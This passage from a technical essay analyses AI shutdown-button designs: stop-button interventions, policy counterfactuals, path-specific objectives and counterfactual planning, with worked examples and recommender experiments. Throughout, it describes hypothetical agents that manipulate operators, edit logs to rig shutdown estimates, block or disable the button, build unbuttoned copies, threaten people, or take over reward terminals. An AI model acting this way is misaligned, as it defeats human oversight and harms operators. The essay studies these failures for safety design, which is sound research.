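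For any positive γ, the operator ends up with a utility of −1/4, below the 0 they would get from a shutdown. The agent would therefore lower the operator's utility by 3/4 of a unit to raise its own by a thousandth of a unit. As with profitable flattery, the change in the request is only a side effect.

The designers' mistake is to treat the absence of a request as a sign that an informed operator is content. In a quarter of cases, the operator isn't content but says nothing, so the bridging assumption fails. The model has no missing arrows, and the designers and the agent both know the correct probabilities. The agent is obedient and cautious, and it has no instrumental control incentive over B. Better causal discovery wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error lies in what the designers take B to mean.

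### Serving the wish instead of the request

One response, used in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is to have the agent infer the operator's preferences from their behaviour and try to satisfy them. The agent's actions then depend on its model of how the operator's wishes lead to requests.

Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an operator who is equally likely to want a shutdown, task 1 or task 2. The right task is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a shutdown 0. Manipulating the operator brings a small benefit but shifts their answer one place along the list. Someone who wants a shutdown asks for task 1, someone who wants task 1 asks for task 2, and someone who wants task 2 asks for a shutdown. An agent that knows this can manipulate the operator and then correct for the shift. But if the answers actually shift the other way, the correcting agent does task 1 for people who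 want a shutdown, does task 2 for people who want task 1, and shuts down for people who want task 2, for an average of about −2/3. An agent that leaves the operator alone and obeys averages 2/3 without knowing how manipulation works.

*Stop button* also tries to serve the wish, but does so by intervention. If W = 1 means that people want to press the button, the agent maximises

P(halt | do(W = 1)) + E[U_N | do(W = 0)]

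where "halt" means that the button goes down and the AI shuts down, within perhaps a minute. Both terms set W from outside, so the agent gains nothing by changing what people want. Everything after the wish still counts, which gives it a reason to keep the button connected and within reach.

Setting the operator's preference instead of the request would help in Example 25. Manipulation would still add γ to the U_N term, but under a preference for shutdown it would now also make the agent run half the time when it should have halted, which lowers its score by β/2. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the agent would score 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 by manipulating the operator and 1 by leaving them alone, so it would leave them alone.

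That result depends on the kind of manipulation. In Example 25, the operator's preference stays the same and only the request goes wrong. If the agent instead talked the operator into liking something harmful, an intervention on the wish would override that persuasion's effect, and the agent would again manipulate them for any positive γ. *Stop button* accepts that the agent believes people can press the button by mistake, for example by tripping, but doesn't believe they can want to press it by mistake. In one of its scenarios, aliens hack people's brains so that they want the AI stopped, and the AI presses the button for them.

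The design also gives the agent a reason to watch people closely and press the button itself as soon as it is sure of their wish, because it can't be certain that someone who wants to press the button will manage it. Designers must also decide whose wish counts, since the original definition, taken literally, stops the AI if any human wants to press the button. Because the agent ignores its influence on the wish, the prospect of a shutdown gives it no reason to behave in ways that people like.

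Setting the wish does nothing about errors at the far end of the causal chain. The author concedes that the agent could arrange to start up again after shutting down, which would satisfy the first term and leave it free to pursue U_N. A commenter pointed out that the agent could also build a copy of itself with no button and then press its own button. The author replied that the proposal also needs a measure of the agent's impact.

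### Do wishes with ordinary causes count?

A commenter on *Stop button* raised a more basic objection. Suppose people see that the AI is preparing to kill everyone and want to stop it. The objective refers to wishes created by an intervention, but these people want to stop the AI because of what they saw. With no sign of an intervention, the AI might lock the doors and carry on. The commenter couldn't see how the AI could treat people's wishes as a reason to stop without gaining a reason to shape those wishes.

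The author replied that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people already want to press the button, do(W = 1) describes the actual situation. The proposed training would also cover such cases. Designers would run the AI's current policy in a simulation, including anything it did to alarm people. They would then make the simulated people want to stop the AI, and penalise the policy if they couldn't. A policy that locked the doors would do badly even when people had good reasons to object.

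This seems to answer the objection as long as the AI chooses a whole policy in advance. A policy can respond only to what the AI observes, and a wish looks the same whether an intervention or a death ray produced it. Another commenter worried that the AI would keep assuming nobody had pressed the button after somebody had. The author similarly replied that training evaluates whole policies, not single actions. The resulting AI behaves as if a hidden fact it can't affect determines whether it should stop, and as if people's wishes reveal that fact.

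The original commenter then asked whether such an AI would frighten people as an experiment. If they still didn't move towards the button, the AI could conclude that it was in a scenario where nobody would ever stop it. The experiment would work if the simulated people reacted normally for a while before the intervention, as the post had suggested. The author corrected that suggestion, explaining that the simulation would fix people's wishes throughout, perhaps with no wish to stop the AI at first and one later, so the AI would learn nothing by frightening them.

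After more revisions, the commenter restated the idea as an AI that is certain its behaviour can't affect how people's desire to stop it varies over time. It aims to halt if that desire ever passes a threshold, and to maximise U_N otherwise. The commenter saw this as progress, but still doubted that the training would produce such an AI.

Part of that doubt was that the AI's belief is false. In the real world, an AI's behaviour does affect whether people want to shut it down, and a capable AI would probably notice. It might then conclude that its training had ended, in which case its behaviour in the simulation would be a poor guide to what it did next. The author expected a neural network to learn the exception, because every training episode would confirm it, but admitted underestimating the problem. The false belief also leads to bad bets. Somebody could offer the AI $100,000 to do something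 very unsafe, on condition that nobody shuts it down. The AI would accept, because it would believe that its behaviour had no effect on whether people wanted to shut it down.

The commenter compared the proposal with a similar design that their own group had studied. In that design, a hidden variable also determines whether the AI should stop, but the AI doesn't treat the button as evidence about that variable. It starts acting as if the variable were true once somebody presses the button. In the *Stop button* version, the AI does treat the button as evidence, so it has a reason to keep the button working, but it must hold a belief that is further from the truth and easier to disrupt.

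An AI could avoid the false belief by knowing how people really react and still maximising the two interventional terms, much as Taylor's agent cares only about rare rolls of a die. But designers would then have to find the variable W in the AI's world model. One proposal is to build separate models of physics and people, connected only through people's bodies, so that designers can swap in people who want to press the button. These simulated people would have to behave as real people do when they want to stop a machine. If their attempts were too narrow or unnatural, the AI might learn to give way only to those and fail to recognise a real one.

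## What happens when the imagined default is wrong, and what have experiments found?

Counterfactual and path-specific objectives both rely on a default, so designers have to estimate what the operator would have done under it. An error the agent can't affect only makes it plan for the wrong probability that the shutdown button will be pressed, but if the agent can affect the estimate, it once again has a reason to interfere.

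### Scoring an agent by what would have happened

A button press is usually riggable, meaning that the agent's choice of policy can change its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace it with another event, Y: the operator would have pressed the button if the agent had followed a default policy π₀ from the start. They call this the policy counterfactual. After a history h of actions and observations, its probability is

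P(Y | h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(B = 1 | s, π₀)

where s is the state of the world before the agent did anything, including facts the agent can't see, such as the operator's plans for the day. The first factor is what the agent has since learned about that state, by Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that a world starting in that state would have led to a press under the default. (The printed formula ends with the agent's actual policy in place of π₀, apparently by a slip.) The agent then maximises

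P(Y | h) · U_S + (1 − P(Y | h)) · U_N.

Neither factor depends on what the agent will do next, which is almost enough to prove that Y is unriggable. The agent's estimate of Y can change as evidence comes in, but no policy raises or lowers it on average.

The default doesn't have to be a good policy. In the wristband example, a robot that asked for ID at every opportunity would average −1, while the robot that gives everybody a wristband averages 0.99. The ID check is a useful default only because it reveals who is an adult.

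For shutdown, the method has a drawback that better modelling can't remove. Suppose the agent starts a fire and the operator presses the button because of it. Under a default of doing nothing, there would have been no fire and the operator wouldn't have pressed the button, so P(Y | h) stays low and the agent carries on with its task. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the policy counterfactual is not useful if people want X, the original event, to give them actual control over the agent. The method suits questions whose answers are settled before the agent acts, such as a customer's age.

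### A log that the agent can edit

The formula also depends on the probability model designers put into it. Suppose their model gives Y a prior probability of 0.5. The agent can read a log of the operator's intentions, and in the model the log is 90 per cent accurate whatever the agent does. The estimate of Y is 0.9 if the log reads "yes" and 0.1 if it reads "no". Each reading has a probability of 0.5 under the model, so the average estimate is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5.

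In reality, the agent can edit the log so that it always reads "no". The estimate is then always 0.1, although the operator's intentions haven't changed, so the agent can rig the event again.

Suppose carrying on scores 100 under U_N and −200 under U_S, and halting scores 0 under both. After a "no", carrying on has an expected score of 0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 200 = 70. After a "yes", its expected score is 0.1 · 100 − 0.9 · 200 = −170, so the agent halts and gets 0. The agent averages 35 with an unedited log and gets 70 every time with an edited one, so it would give up almost 35 units of utility to edit the log.

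The theorem still holds, but only for averages taken under the model that defines Y. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke want designers to apply their methods using the agent's own estimate of the world. An agent that computes Y with a model that includes the editing learns nothing from a "no" that it wrote itself. Its estimate stays at 0.5 and carrying on is worth 50 − 100 = −50, so it halts, which is worth 0. Editing the log would then leave it 35 worse off. The definition of Y therefore has to update as the agent learns, which a formula fixed before deployment won't do.

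A wrong accuracy figure causes a different problem. Suppose the log is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the agent can't influence it. The average estimate is still 0.5, so the agent has nothing to rig. But it trusts the log too much, so it carries on after a "no", even though the real probability of Y is then 0.4 and carrying on is worth 60 − 80 = −20.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same learning rule can be safe under one set of beliefs and riggable under another. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. Banking pays more. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give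 either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whoever the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child still determines whose answer counts.

Unriggability is too weak a condition. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the setup is unriggable. The agent swaps and then loses on purpose, which is much easier than winning. As in the example of the coin and the arm, the agent leaves a probability unchanged but changes which cases the event occurs in.

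The paper therefore defines a stronger property, calling a process uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. The policy counterfactual has this property when its model is right. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there. The edited log is like the agent's own note, but the formula treats it as the original.

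One experiment used a small grid where a simulated robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the robot's reward. For each set of beliefs, the experiment included 1,000 training runs of an ordinary learner and a counterfactual one. The counterfactual learner's default was to walk to the mother and ask her.

| The parents' answers | Ordinary learner expects | Ordinary learner gets | Counterfactual learner gets |
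|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because only an actual answer changes its reward. In the second row, it avoids asking and goes for the money.

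These results don't test a wrong default, because the paper scores both learners by the mother's answer, which is also the answer the default specifies. If the father's answer were the right one, the counterfactual learner in the third row would average 2.25 by the same arithmetic, when it could have got 5.2 by asking him.

### Three sources for a default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply the default value of a delicate state for a path-specific objective. Applied to a button, they look like this:

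| Default | How designers get the value | When it suits a button |
|---|---|---|
| A default policy | Simulate what the operator would do if the agent followed a trusted policy | The simulation is good enough to predict the operator |
| A rule for the state | Use a formula for how requests usually arise | Requests follow a known pattern |
| A frozen state | Record the present value and keep it | Nobody is likely to change their mind soon |

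Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy to be the most principled option and the other two to be heuristics. Freezing the state looks particularly awkward for a button, because the button is unpressed while the agent is working, so the agent would plan as if nobody would ever press it.

As before, the agent's action must not influence the default. The default also must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training converges to an optimal policy wouldn't apply if it did.

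An error that respects these conditions is fairly mild. Take the earlier agent, which gets 100 points for running and loses 1 point if it flatters its operator. If designers set the default probability of a request at 0.1 when it should be 0.4, doing nothing scores 90 and flattery scores 89, so the agent still has no reason to flatter. But it does prepare badly. Suppose that getting ready for a clean stop lowers its score by 1 and saves 5 points if a request comes. Preparing is worth 0.4 · 5 − 1 = 1 at the correct probability, but −0.5 at 0.1, so the agent doesn't prepare.

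A missed arrow is worse, as with the default that designers predicted from the operator's mood. Suppose their rule instead sets the probability of a request at 0.1 plus 0.1 for each complaint that day, and there are usually three complaints. The designers believe that complaints depend only on the customers, but the agent can divert complaints to a folder that nobody reads, which lowers its utility by 1. The rule then gives 0.1, so diverting complaints is worth 0.9 · 100 − 1 = 89, compared with 60 for leaving them alone. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to hide complaints, even if the operator never looks at them and hiding them doesn't change any real requests.

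Designers could use complaints made before the agent's present action, which the agent can no longer change. This removes its incentive to influence them, but mistakes can still accumulate. In the scheme of Farquhar and colleagues, each new decision starts from the current state. If the agent's work has already made the operator less likely to request a shutdown, the next default starts from that lower probability.

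### Planning in a world with a dead button

The agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) learns a model of the world and uses it to build a deliberately inaccurate "planning world", instead of trying to estimate what would really have happened. In the planning world, the agent keeps running even if somebody presses the stop button. The agent works out the best action there and performs it in the real world, where separate code stops it if somebody presses the real button. It has no direct reason to guard the button, because it loses nothing from a press in the planning world. Unlike the policy counterfactual, this design still stops the agent when the agent itself provoked the press.

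Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. An ordinary agent with this terminal takes it over, because typing in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 is worth more to it than making 10 paperclips. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that the function now in the terminal scores every future step. The agent then gains nothing by typing in a new one, so it makes paperclips. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a frozen default.

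Designers assume a dead button in the planning world without having to believe the real one is dead, so they can't be wrong about it as they could be about a forecast. The rest of the planning world is learned, though, and has to be accurate. Holtman warns that if the learned model is wrong in an unlucky way, an action that looks best in the planning world may damage the stop mechanism in the real one.

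Even an accurate planning world leaves the agent with what Holtman calls indirect incentives. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might consider threatening people until they help. The people in the planning world behave like real people, and they are more likely to give in to a threat if they can't reach a stop button. The agent therefore has a reason to block the button before threatening them.

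The choice of variable matters too. The terminal agent is indifferent to its terminal's signal but not to the terminal's metal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a supply of scrap nearby that is easier to get. This works only if the agent learns where the scrap is and how easy it is to get.

With white-box models, designers could also edit the planning world on purpose, for example by giving people weapons they don't have, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. Holtman thinks this might make the terminal agent more dangerous, because people in its planning world don't have a working terminal and may attack the agent. In Holtman's view, designers need several independent mechanisms because no single one brings the risk to zero.

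### Two early experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments on path-specific objectives in 2022. In the grid task, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 for taking the long route and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The experimenters keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 11 for pushing the person.

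| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, frozen default | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent takes a random action one time in ten. Occasionally it pushes the person into the river by accident, and then it deliberately takes the short way, because the person is now in the river in the default too. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable, since the agent adapts to changes without setting out to cause them. This might be less welcome with an off-button, because an agent that broke the button by accident would then take full advantage of the broken button.

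The task doesn't include a wrong default, but we can work out the effect of one from the payoffs. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that the person will soon step off the path to swim in the river. The agent then scores the short way at 10 and sets off along it, but finds the person still there and can't get past. It doesn't push them, because under the default they are already in the water.

Their other experiment simulates a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users click on what they like, return more often if they get good recommendations, and become slightly more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. This rewards recommenders for making their users predictable. The users' preferences are the delicate state, but the recommender is allowed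 to try to increase users' loyalty to the service.

The experimenters changed the score that decides which recommenders survive, using each of three defaults. One froze preferences at their starting values, and another simulated how they would have developed under a default policy of random recommendations. The third used a rule that makes each user's favourite topic a little more popular at every step. Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, with the default policy marginally ahead. Accuracy and loyalty hardly changed, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

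Preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with completely random recommendations, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, whether or not it gains from the change. An older method, which moved recommenders to a different set of users at every step, produced less drift early on but more by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

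The three defaults make different assumptions about how preferences develop, so they can't all be right, yet they worked about equally well. This is weak evidence that cutting the dependence on the agent's action matters more than getting the default exactly right. Preferences moved only slightly from their starting point under any of the training methods, so the defaults probably didn't disagree by much. Nobody tried a badly wrong default, or one that the recommender could influence.

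The experiments are even weaker evidence about shutdown. Neither includes an operator who might stop the agent. The researchers wrote both simulations, so they knew every causal link, and neither agent could discover a route they had overlooked. Preferences also drift gradually, so a frozen default has a good chance of being nearly right, whereas a default of "unpressed" becomes completely wrong the moment the button is pressed.

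Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The closest later work is a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained recommenders on engagement, then added reward for content that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The added reward gives the recommender a reason to stay close to two defaults at once, which the paper describes as hedging, but it doesn't cut a causal path.

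Without the extra terms, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by the random-recommendation default. With the terms, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. Avoiding the shift reduced engagement by nearly a third.

Carroll and colleagues also tested what happens when the model of the users is itself learned, and so somewhat wrong. They trained both kinds of recommender on simulated users from a learned model, then added up the three scores:

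| Recommender | True total | Total according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With both defaults | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly. Its score for the safer one was nearly right, but it gave the more manipulative, engagement-only one over twice its true score. A designer could have relied on the model to choose between the two, but it might have misled them about whether the engagement-only system was good enough. The researchers built this environment so that a recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences, and they don't claim that real users would react the same way.

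### Influence without an incentive

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that an agent with no control incentive can still behave as if it were manipulating people. They made this argument about the recommender that is rewarded for the clicks it would have got if its users' opinions had stayed the same.

In one example, an AI in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when the players buy weapons. A beginner who loses to a strong opponent with an expensive mace will overrate maces and buy one. To prevent this, designers have the AI predict purchases as though the beginner's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. But watching the mace in use also teaches the beginner how to fight with one. Opinion and skill change together in every match, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them leads to the purchase. If the AI's model treats skill as the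 cause, restoring the original opinion doesn't change the prediction, and the AI keeps choosing opponents with maces.

This could simply be an error in the model, since the opinion may be the real cause. The AI has either no observations of a player who has learned to use a mace without coming to overrate it, or only a few unusual ones. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how well weapons work and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then choose everyone's opponents based on how this one person behaves.

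Now suppose the model is right and skill really is what sells maces. The AI still chooses the same opponents, and beginners still end up overrating maces. The same can happen with an off-button. Suppose soothing reports save an agent time because the operator asks fewer questions, and they also make the operator less likely to request a shutdown. An agent that ignores shutdown requests will still write soothing reports. Earlier examples, such as profitable flattery and the manipulation in Example 25, work the same way. Under Armstrong and Gorman's argument, the influence can also be systematic. If questions and shutdown requests always fall together, an agent that gets better at reducing one also gets better at reducing the other.

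Tom Everitt, who helped develop the incentive criterion, accepted that side effects remain possible, especially when the variable is correlated with utility. He and his colleagues had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish such effects from the means to an agent's goal. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were targeting the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here.

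Holtman defended the method with a different example. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a visitor who doesn't click on one leaves. Each post about cats has a 50 per cent chance of a click. The first post about pandas has only a 40 per cent chance, but anyone who reads it grows so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts average 0.4 · 5 = 2 clicks and five cat posts average about 1, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that ignores its influence on opinions estimates about 0.7 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats. The cut therefore removes some manipulation, though it can't remove all of it.

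For the game, Holtman suggested adding the player's skill to the graph and cutting that path as well. Designers can do the same for other correlated variables, but each cut makes the agent worse at selling weapons, until choosing opponents at random would work just as well. Holtman's paper makes the general point that deleting every utility node would reliably make an agent indifferent, but would also remove any connection between its reward and its behaviour.

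Armstrong and Gorman preferred to base the counterfactual on a future random event that is independent of everything the agent does. Armstrong's 2010 method uses a quantum measurement, and Taylor's similarly uses a die. An operator's decision can be correlated with skill or with soothing reports. These methods avoid that by putting a random device between the operator and the agent, but they lead to the bad bets described earlier.

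Even a correct default can lead an agent to change the thing it is supposed to leave alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Without an AI assistant, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there, even once he is miserable. The change in his preferences is a side effect of making him a poet, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

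Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the assistant may act only in ways that let people's preferences develop as they would have without the assistant. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

If designers don't want to go that far, they need what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad when nobody is trying to influence it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or used as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a state protects it if it is stable, but not if ordinary, well-meant activity can damage it. In their own recommender simulation, for example, random recommendations were enough to make preferences drift.

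One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a state is stable. They treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter attempts to influence them from many directions. An operator's readiness to press an off-button hasn't been tested in this way. Someone who has worked for a year beside an agent that never needed stopping will probably watch it less closely, even if the agent had nothing to gain from this.

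## Can designers obtain the causal graph they need?

To remove an incentive by cutting causal paths, designers need to know which paths exist. If their design uses a default, they also need to know what would have happened without the agent's influence. Experiments can settle much of this. For example, setting one of two matching variables shows whether it causes the other. But some designs depend on comparing two versions of the same event, only one of which can happen. Designers might also try to get this causal knowledge from the agent, which may understand its surroundings better than they do.

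### What unlimited experiments can't settle

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when controlled experiments are enough to calculate an effect along chosen paths. In their example, the drug AZT can give AIDS patients pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both medicines affect survival. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same painkillers as they would have without it, but not if they took the same antibiotics.

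Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics, whereas headaches affect it only through painkillers. To remove only the effect through antibiotics, researchers need to know whether each patient would have pneumonia with AZT, to calculate the direct effect, and whether the same patient would have it without AZT, to determine antibiotic use. They can't observe both, because each patient either takes AZT or doesn't.

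An off-button is usually in the same position as the antibiotics. Operators press it because of how the work is going, and how the work is going also affects the agent's score directly. Suppose an agent makes batches of some product at a slow pace, which is the default, or at a fast pace. The operator requests a shutdown (B = 1) exactly when a batch develops a fault:

pace → fault → request → output

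The pace and the fault also affect output directly. A finished batch is worth 9 at the slow pace and 30 at the fast pace, but 0 if it has a fault or the operator interrupts it. To make the agent ignore its influence on the request, the designers set the request to what it would have been at the slow pace, but let the pace and the fault affect output as usual.

Trials show faults in one third of slow batches and two thirds of fast ones. Two models from Avin and colleagues' proof, relabelled here, fit these results. In both, batches come in three equally likely types that nobody can tell apart beforehand:

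| Batch type | Model 1, slow | Model 1, fast | Model 2, slow | Model 2, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Fault | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| b | No fault | Fault | No fault | Fault |
| c | No fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |

The slow pace scores 2/3 · 9 = 6 in both models. In Model 1, the fast pace scores 0, because every batch would have a fault at one pace or the other. In Model 2, type a has no fault at either pace, so the fast pace scores 1/3 · 30 = 10. The agent should therefore work slowly if Model 1 is right and fast if Model 2 is right.

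The two models predict the same result for every experiment, including any that sets the pace, the fault and the request in any combination. They differ only in which batches would have had a fault at both paces, which no experiment can show because nobody can make the same batch twice. Avin and colleagues use their own outcome variable and get a probability of 0 in one model and 1/6 in the other.

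Avin and colleagues call a variable like the fault a recanting witness. The action affects this variable, which then affects the outcome through both a path that designers keep and a path that they cut. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that the name fits because the calculation treats the variable as responding to the real treatment on one path and to the baseline on another, like a witness who changes their story. In a graph with no hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Avin and colleagues also show that every effect that passes this test is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action.

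The objective of Farquhar and colleagues fails the test when it covers more than one step. The agent's first action affects the robust state S₁, which affects both later rewards and the next delicate state, Z₂. They keep the path to the rewards but delete the arrow from S₁ to Z₂, which makes S₁ a recanting witness. (Their statement of the test includes a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, but they apply the test correctly.) With a single step, the only arrow to cut starts at the action, so designers can observe how the delicate state behaves under the default and set it to those values while the agent tries something else.

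Counterfactual objectives face the same obstacle. Suppose the agent works fast and the batch has no fault. If the agent had worked slowly instead, the operator would certainly have requested a shutdown in Model 1 and certainly not in Model 2. Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual would therefore have the agent maximise U_S in Model 1 and U_N in Model 2.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

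A common assumption in causal modelling is that the hidden influences on different variables are independent. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports that this isn't enough when there is a recanting witness. Designers also have to assume something about how a single variable's values under two different actions are related.

Designers could assume that whether a batch would have a fault at one pace is independent of whether it would have one at the other. Then 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9 of batches would have no fault at either pace, and the fast pace would score 6.67. Or they could assume that working faster never prevents a fault, which rules out Model 1 and gives the fast pace a score of 10.

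Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem. If a fault and a shutdown each subtracted a fixed amount from output, designers would only need to know how often each occurs. This exception seems unlikely to help with an off-button, because stopping the work changes how much a fault reduces output.

Without any of these assumptions, designers can still work out a range and see which conclusions hold throughout it. Let q be the share of fault-free fast batches that would also have had no fault at the slow pace. The fast pace then scores 10q:

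| Assumption | q | Score at the fast pace | Better pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batch is fault-free at both paces | 0 | 0 | Slow |
| Break-even point | 0.6 | 6 | Equal |
| Faults at the two paces are independent | 0.67 | 6.67 | Fast |
| Working faster never prevents a fault | 1 | 10 | Fast |

This is a simple sensitivity analysis. No trial can measure q, but an engineer who knows why the faults occur might be confident that it is above 0.6, which would settle the choice of pace. Under the assumption of independence, the fast pace is only narrowly better.

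A simulator can provide an exact answer, but the answer depends on how the programmer uses random numbers, which is another assumption. Designers can save the simulator's random numbers, run a batch slowly and note whether the operator makes a request. They can then rerun the same batch at the fast pace with that request imposed. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation for this reason. However, a programmer could write either Model 1 or Model 2 as a simulator, and both would match every real trial.

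A wrong assumption of this kind does limited damage, like a wrong default that the agent can't influence. The agent may choose a pace the designers wouldn't have wanted, but in both simulators it gains nothing by changing the request.

Designers can easily make such an assumption without noticing. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) observes that adding a variable to a graph can make a path-specific effect impossible to identify. The paper considers this counterintuitive, since more information ought to help, and proposes a different definition that avoids the problem. In the batch example, designers who left the fault out of their graph would multiply the two-thirds chance of no request at the slow pace by the average of 10 for uninterrupted fast work. They would get 6.67, the same result as assuming independence. Adding the fault to the graph loses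 no information and shows that the 6.67 depended on that assumption.

### Choosing an objective that needs less

Medical statisticians are still working on this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides a treatment's effect among four paths. In the batch example, pace would affect output directly, through the fault alone, through the fault and then the request, and through the request alone. Without stronger assumptions, researchers can't separate the effects of the two paths through the fault, but by the paper's definitions they can still find the sum of those effects.

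Some researchers study a different effect, in which the intermediate variable has the same value on every path. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) takes this approach and uses proxy measurements to handle hidden common causes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies a similar effect. It also describes the standard method, which assumes that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds even when researchers can observe the intermediate variable.

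This approach has a drawback for an off-button. If designers gave the fault its slow-pace value on every path, the agent would ignore its influence on faults as well as on requests. The fast pace would score 2/3 · 30 = 20, which leaves out the extra faults it causes.

Causal indifference avoids the comparison altogether. With the request set to B = 0, the fast pace averages 10 and the slow pace 6 in both models, because neither calculation asks what the same batch would have done at another pace. The designs therefore differ in how much causal knowledge they need:

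| Design | What designers need to know | Can experiments supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, 2015 | Average results of each action with and without a press | Yes |
| Causal indifference | Average results with the button forced up and forced down | Yes |
| Path-specific objective that cuts only arrows leaving the action | How requests arise under the default, and the results when designers set the request | Yes, if there are no hidden common causes |
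| Path-specific objective that also cuts arrows from the work to the request | How the same run would have gone under two different actions | Only with added assumptions |
| Policy counterfactual | Whether the operator would have pressed in this case under the default | Only with added assumptions |

"Yes" here means in principle. Finding out what a capable agent does with its off-button forced up might not be a safe experiment.

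### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent that copes well when its surroundings change presumably knows something about what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a formal version of this idea. The theorem covers an agent that has one decision and one utility and knows which intervention has occurred. Each intervention changes a variable without regard to the values of the others, such as by fixing it or adding noise to it. If the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables upstream of its utility.

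*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. To keep its utility high despite disturbances, the agent must know how utility depends on its direct causes. It must then know what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent predicts whether the operator will press the button, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Designers want to know x, the probability of a press when an alarm sounds. They tell the agent that they will sound the alarm with probability m and otherwise jam the button so that it can't be pressed. The probability of a press is then mx, so the agent should predict a press only when mx exceeds 0.5. If it switches to predicting a press at m = 0.625, then x is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

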